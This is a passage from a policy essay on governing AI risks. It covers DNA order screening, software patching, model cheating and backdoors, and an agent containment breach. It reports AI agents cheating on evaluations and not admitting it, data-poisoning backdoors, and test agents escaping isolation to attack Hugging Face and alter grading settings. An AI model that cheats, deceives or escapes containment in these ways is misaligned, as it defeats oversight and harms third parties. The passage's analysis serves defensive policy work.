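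The EU's database won't do this for the clinic. Providers register most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, and public authorities register their use of them, but private deployers don't have to register. The authority should also keep part of any register confidential, because a list of clinics that run a faulty model would be very useful to hackers. The EU already keeps register entries for AI in policing and border control confidential.

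Registration doesn't make installers competent, and careless ones are the most likely to ignore it. A pharmacy network could prevent much of that evasion by refusing agents without a registration number. The authority could then inspect a random sample of registered installations each year, including those that doctors set up themselves, and publish how many failed. If trained integrators' installations failed much less often than the rest, a state would have evidence for a licensing law, which the history of electricians can't provide.

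## Attackers and faulty models

The firms that hid their wiring from Boston's inspectors were trying to save money, and neither they nor their customers wanted a shop to burn down. Codes, certificates and insurance work on people like these, who will avoid an accident if somebody shows them how or makes carelessness expensive. An attacker wants to cause damage, so someone who downloads a model to break into the clinic's computers won't apply for a certificate, buy insurance or register with anyone.

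The same rules also fail to catch faulty models, but for different reasons. A clinic may follow every rule and still be unable to detect a fault in the model it installed, and some models do harm before they reach any customer.

### Screening orders for DNA

An attacker who ignores every rule about AI may still have to buy something from a company that can refuse the sale. In biology that is usually synthetic DNA. A virus is a short stretch of genetic code in a protein shell, and companies will make DNA to order from a sequence that a customer sends online. In 2002 researchers in New York State built a working poliovirus from DNA without an existing virus. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) puts the cost of the genetic material at $300,000 then and less than $1,000 now.

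A supplier that screens orders checks both the DNA and the buyer. Software compares the order with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, all the newest standards recommend that suppliers verify every customer's identity, but ask about credentials and purpose only when an order contains a sequence of concern. The supplier should refuse a suspicious order and, where appropriate, report it.

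Several free programs do the first check. Checking customers costs more because a person has to look up their publications and employers. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18 with no loss of accuracy. This supports the argument in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that how AI can improve biological defences deserves at least as much attention as how it threatens them.

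Roughly 200 companies make gene-length DNA. According to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), members of the industry's main screening group have most of the world's capacity. But an attacker needs only one careless supplier. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to order 78 of the smallpox genome's roughly 185,000 letters for delivery to a house in London. Nearly twenty years later, IFP's researchers had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to their shared office, and nobody asked them any questions.

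*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes an audit in which 36 of 38 companies supplied what the testers ordered. The industry disputes what the audit proved. IFP acknowledges disputes over the methods of such tests, but says unpublished studies, done with companies and governments, support the general finding. Outsiders can't check those studies, so the true failure rate is uncertain. A buyer who receives one fragment is also still far from making a working virus. Even so, these results give little reason to think voluntary screening would stop a determined buyer.

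The incentives are worse than they were for electrical testing. Merrill's laboratory answered to insurers who paid for fire damage, but a DNA company pays nothing if a stranger misuses its product, and without good records investigators would struggle to trace the DNA back to the company. The danger also seems remote because no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, the head of one DNA company calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system" and asks for enforceable rules. Westinghouse's delegate made much the same argument about cheap competitors in 1896.

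### How much coverage is enough

Suppose an attacker orders from randomly chosen suppliers until an order gets through or the police catch them. A share *c* of suppliers screen orders, and each catches 90% of dangerous ones, so any one order gets through with probability *p* = 1 − 0.9*c*. If each blocked order leads the police to the attacker with probability *r*, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

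| Suppliers that screen | First order gets through | Attacker eventually succeeds if half of blocked orders lead to arrest | The same if one in ten do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% | 92% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% | 80% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% | 53% |

If nobody follows up blocked orders, the attacker always succeeds in the end. For a supplier, reporting a suspicious order therefore matters about as much as blocking it.

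IFP's own model also allows for attackers who don't order at all because of the risk. In this model, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly once more than 50 to 60% of suppliers screen. IFP's target is 80%, provided attackers can't tell which suppliers don't screen. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did.

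The comparison makes screening look a bit more effective than it is. A professional car thief steals many cars, so a small risk on each one adds up to a large risk of prison. An attacker who needs a single delivery takes the risk only once, and may not care much about prison.

### What the law requires in 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes DNA screening a condition of federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the screening software and the suppliers by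 trying to fool them. Researchers who break the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

This is a large improvement on the American guidance of 2010, which was voluntary and applied only to pieces of 200 letters or more. But the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to seek federal funding. It will mainly affect attackers indirectly, if suppliers find it simpler to screen everyone than to separate federally funded customers from the rest.

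It may also work against the ambiguity that IFP wants. Grant-holders have to know which suppliers are certified, and an attacker could use the same information to avoid them. A rule for the whole market would remove this problem. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Commerce Department write such rules. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and pass the result early in its next term.

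Mehta and Hopkins (2026) show in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the law elsewhere is mostly weaker or unfinished. The supplier shares in the table come from IFP.

| Place | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| China (33% of gene-length suppliers) | No national screening policy, though some of the largest companies screen voluntarily |
| United States (25%) | Binding on buyers with federal life-science funding, in stages until October 2027 |
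| European Union (11%) | A proposed law would bind all sellers, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since 2024 |
| New Zealand | A bill that would require screening has stalled |

Export law fills some of the gap. According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, more than 50 countries have export rules that in practice make suppliers screen orders. But those rules punish a supplier only for sending dangerous sequences abroad without a licence, so they don't cover sales within a country.

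American demand may have a larger effect. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40% of the market. They also estimate that a rule covering all of these buyers could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to them. IFP knows of at least one German company that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

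Two biosecurity experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in Science, welcome screening but see gaps in the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT says a buyer could split an order into pieces too short to screen and spread them across several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules for desktop DNA machines apply only to new ones, and that people can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She says vaccines and hospital preparedness also deserve more money.

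Screening lists catch sequences that somebody has already identified as dangerous, but AI tools can design new ones that aren't listed. Google DeepMind has developed a trial watermark for AI-designed proteins, and NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a way to help suppliers recognise them. The watermark is a control at the source that makes suppliers' screening work better, but only for designs from tools that include it. IFP is probably right that AI-designed sequences aren't yet the most urgent problem, because an attacker who can find a supplier that doesn't screen doesn't need to disguise the order.

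Screening still looks like good value. IFP cites an analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe that found £3.50 of benefit for every £1 Britain spent on mandatory screening. Any such figure depends heavily on a guess about how often someone would otherwise cause a pandemic. But screening would be worth the money even if that guess were several times too high, because the cost is low and the possible loss is enormous.

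### Repairing software

Hackers don't have to buy anything as conspicuous as DNA, so the main defence is to repair software flaws before hackers can exploit them. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, recall that internet worms spread from one computer to the next and caused billions of dollars in damage. The response was to improve defences rather than restrict access to computers. Software companies paid people who reported flaws, tested their products automatically, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at repairing software already in use.

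Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers, and one patch protects everyone who installs it. But a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and an open-weight model has already turned Firefox patches into working attacks. The organisations that install patches last are then most at risk.

### Targets that repair slowly

Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended and at real risk. They consider the AI companies' programmes for defenders important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted security testing for organisations that can't do it themselves, and rewards for researchers who report flaws in products made outside the technology industry.

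After a flaw is found, organisations still have to install the repair. Suppose a well-run group of organisations halves its number of unrepaired sites every 2 days, while a poorly funded group takes 30 days for each halving. After *t* days, the share of sites still exposed is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the halving time in days.

| When attackers are ready | Exposed in the well-run group | Exposed in the poorly funded group | Exposed if the poorly funded group cuts its halving time to 5 days |
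|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | 18% | 89% | 50% |
| Day 2 | 50% | 95% | 76% |

If AI brings the attack forward from day 5 to day 2, the well-run group's exposure increases more, because the poorly funded group was already exposed. Repairing six times as fast would help the poorly funded group somewhat, but three quarters of it would still be open to attackers who are ready on day 2. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds for any target that repairs much more slowly than attackers work.

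So advice to repair faster is not enough for a small hospital, and a longer list of flaws may not help at all if nobody there has time to fix them. The hospital would do better to have somebody else make the repairs, for example by using software that updates itself or a hosting company that can repair thousands of websites at once. If scanners or other machines can't be updated, the hospital can keep them off the internet and separate from its office computers. It should also keep copies of its records where an intruder can't reach them, because some attacks will succeed.

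Much of this is ordinary security work that predates AI, and governments could pay for it now. AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to invest in basic protections and AI-assisted defence. But a school or small hospital may lack the money and staff to follow that advice.

### Models that cheat

AI models aren't interchangeable in the way that sources of electricity are, even when they seem equally good at a job. A kettle works the same on electricity from any power station, as long as the voltage and frequency are right, so a householder doesn't need to know which station supplied it.

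AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, the cheating included looking up answers online and attacking unrelated systems, and more capable models were no more likely to cheat. AISI's researchers suspect that the cheating comes from how developers train the models, which a deployer can't see. Asking a model about its own conduct is little help, because the models failed to admit that they were cheating, and when users challenged them, fewer than half said it was wrong.

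Even a crude test would help a deployer avoid the worst models. Suppose the clinic's integrator runs ten scenarios in which a model could cheat. A model that cheats half the time would pass all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. One that cheats 4% of the time would pass about two times in three, and one that cheats 1% of the time about nine times in ten. Telling those last two apart reliably would take hundreds of scenarios, so an outside laboratory should do that testing instead of the clinic.

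METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases outside formal tests in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and some deception. The list can't show how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble or how many incidents went unnoticed.

Limits outside the model deal with most of these risks for the renewal agent. If an assistant has broad access to email, files and the web, its deployer depends much more on the developer having trained it well.

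### Faults hidden in training data

Some faults are harder to find because an attacker planted them deliberately. A backdoor is a hidden fault that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker who can add poisoned examples to the training data may be able to create a backdoor, and it can survive later training on clean data.

Both results come from small models, so it's unclear how well they apply to the largest ones. They matter to the clinic because its integrator fine-tuned the model on old renewal decisions, and someone else may have fine-tuned the downloaded copy before that. A hash confirms that the clinic is running the file the inspector approved, but not that the file was sound.

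Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor either. If the trigger occurs by chance in one case in a million, a test with 48,000 cases has less than a 5% chance of including it, and an attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs by chance. The clinic can still limit the damage. With the specimen code in force, a triggered agent could send at most 100 renewals a day, all for drugs on the list. But if a thousand clinics used the same model and someone triggered all their agents on one morning, the agents could send up to 100,000 renewals that day, and the pharmacy network would have to detect the surge.

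Finding the cause requires access to the training data and to records of who supplied it, which normally only the developer and anyone who fine-tuned the model could have. A deployer can refuse to buy from a company that keeps no such records, but can't reconstruct them afterwards.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI. Agents taking a cybersecurity test were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and the attack lasted six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

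Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, told Axios that the agents went on coordinating after they had found the test's answers. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) also reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. On 19 July, five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

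The model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It had no customers, so neither rules for deployers nor a ban on releasing dangerous models would have stopped it.

People had believed that one or two agents carried out the attack, but METR's outside review put the number at about 700. Early reports also described an attempt to steal the answers, whereas METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. This affects the remedy, since locking up the answers wouldn't remove that aim. The investigation was modest. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and concentrated on a single week (METR, 2026). They depended on OpenAI for access, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions other than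 what the report notes.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. This currently depends largely on the companies' cooperation. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. A lawsuit may make developers more careful, but it comes after the damage and could take years.

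A better precedent from electrical history is the American code of 1897, which required power stations to test for leakage every day. A comparable rule would require developers to check their test agents' traffic daily for unapproved connections and show the results to an outsider. Such a check should find an unauthorised message board with tens of thousands of messages, at least until agents learn to hide one better.

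### Which harms still need controls at the source

The need for controls at the source is clearest for incidents during development, because only the developer can restrain a model that hasn't left the developer's systems. The useful controls are strict isolation of tests, continuous monitoring, compulsory reports and investigators with a legal right of access. Open-weight models undermine limits on release, which are meant to keep a capability scarce, but they don't undermine these controls in the same way, because the controls are meant to make experiments safe.

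Defending against biological attacks requires both kinds of protection. Governments should first require all suppliers to screen orders, because screening is cheap and helps regardless of which model, if any, the attacker used. But with 80% of suppliers screening and half of blocked orders leading to an arrest, the attacker in the example still succeeded 44% of the time. That is too high when the harm could be a pandemic and vaccines take a long time to deploy. Until screening is much tighter, there is a good case for withholding the weights of any model that would substantially help someone make a pathogen.

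Source controls can give defenders a few months' head start against hackers. That was enough for Mozilla, but it would be little use to a hospital that fixes its software slowly. Most lasting protection has to come from software fixes that reach small organisations automatically and from systems that can survive a break-in.

Cheating and hidden faults are mostly manageable when an agent has a short list of permitted actions, because the limits hold whatever is wrong with the model. A deployer that gives an agent broad access has to rely on the developer's training and records, and should be able to demand evidence of both. An open-weight developer abroad may ignore that demand, and the deployer should then give that developer's model less access.

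Even the rules for development will cover less over time. As training gets cheaper, more organisations, including some that no regulator has heard of, will be able to run experiments like OpenAI's. Platforms like Hugging Face will have to withstand those organisations' agents too.
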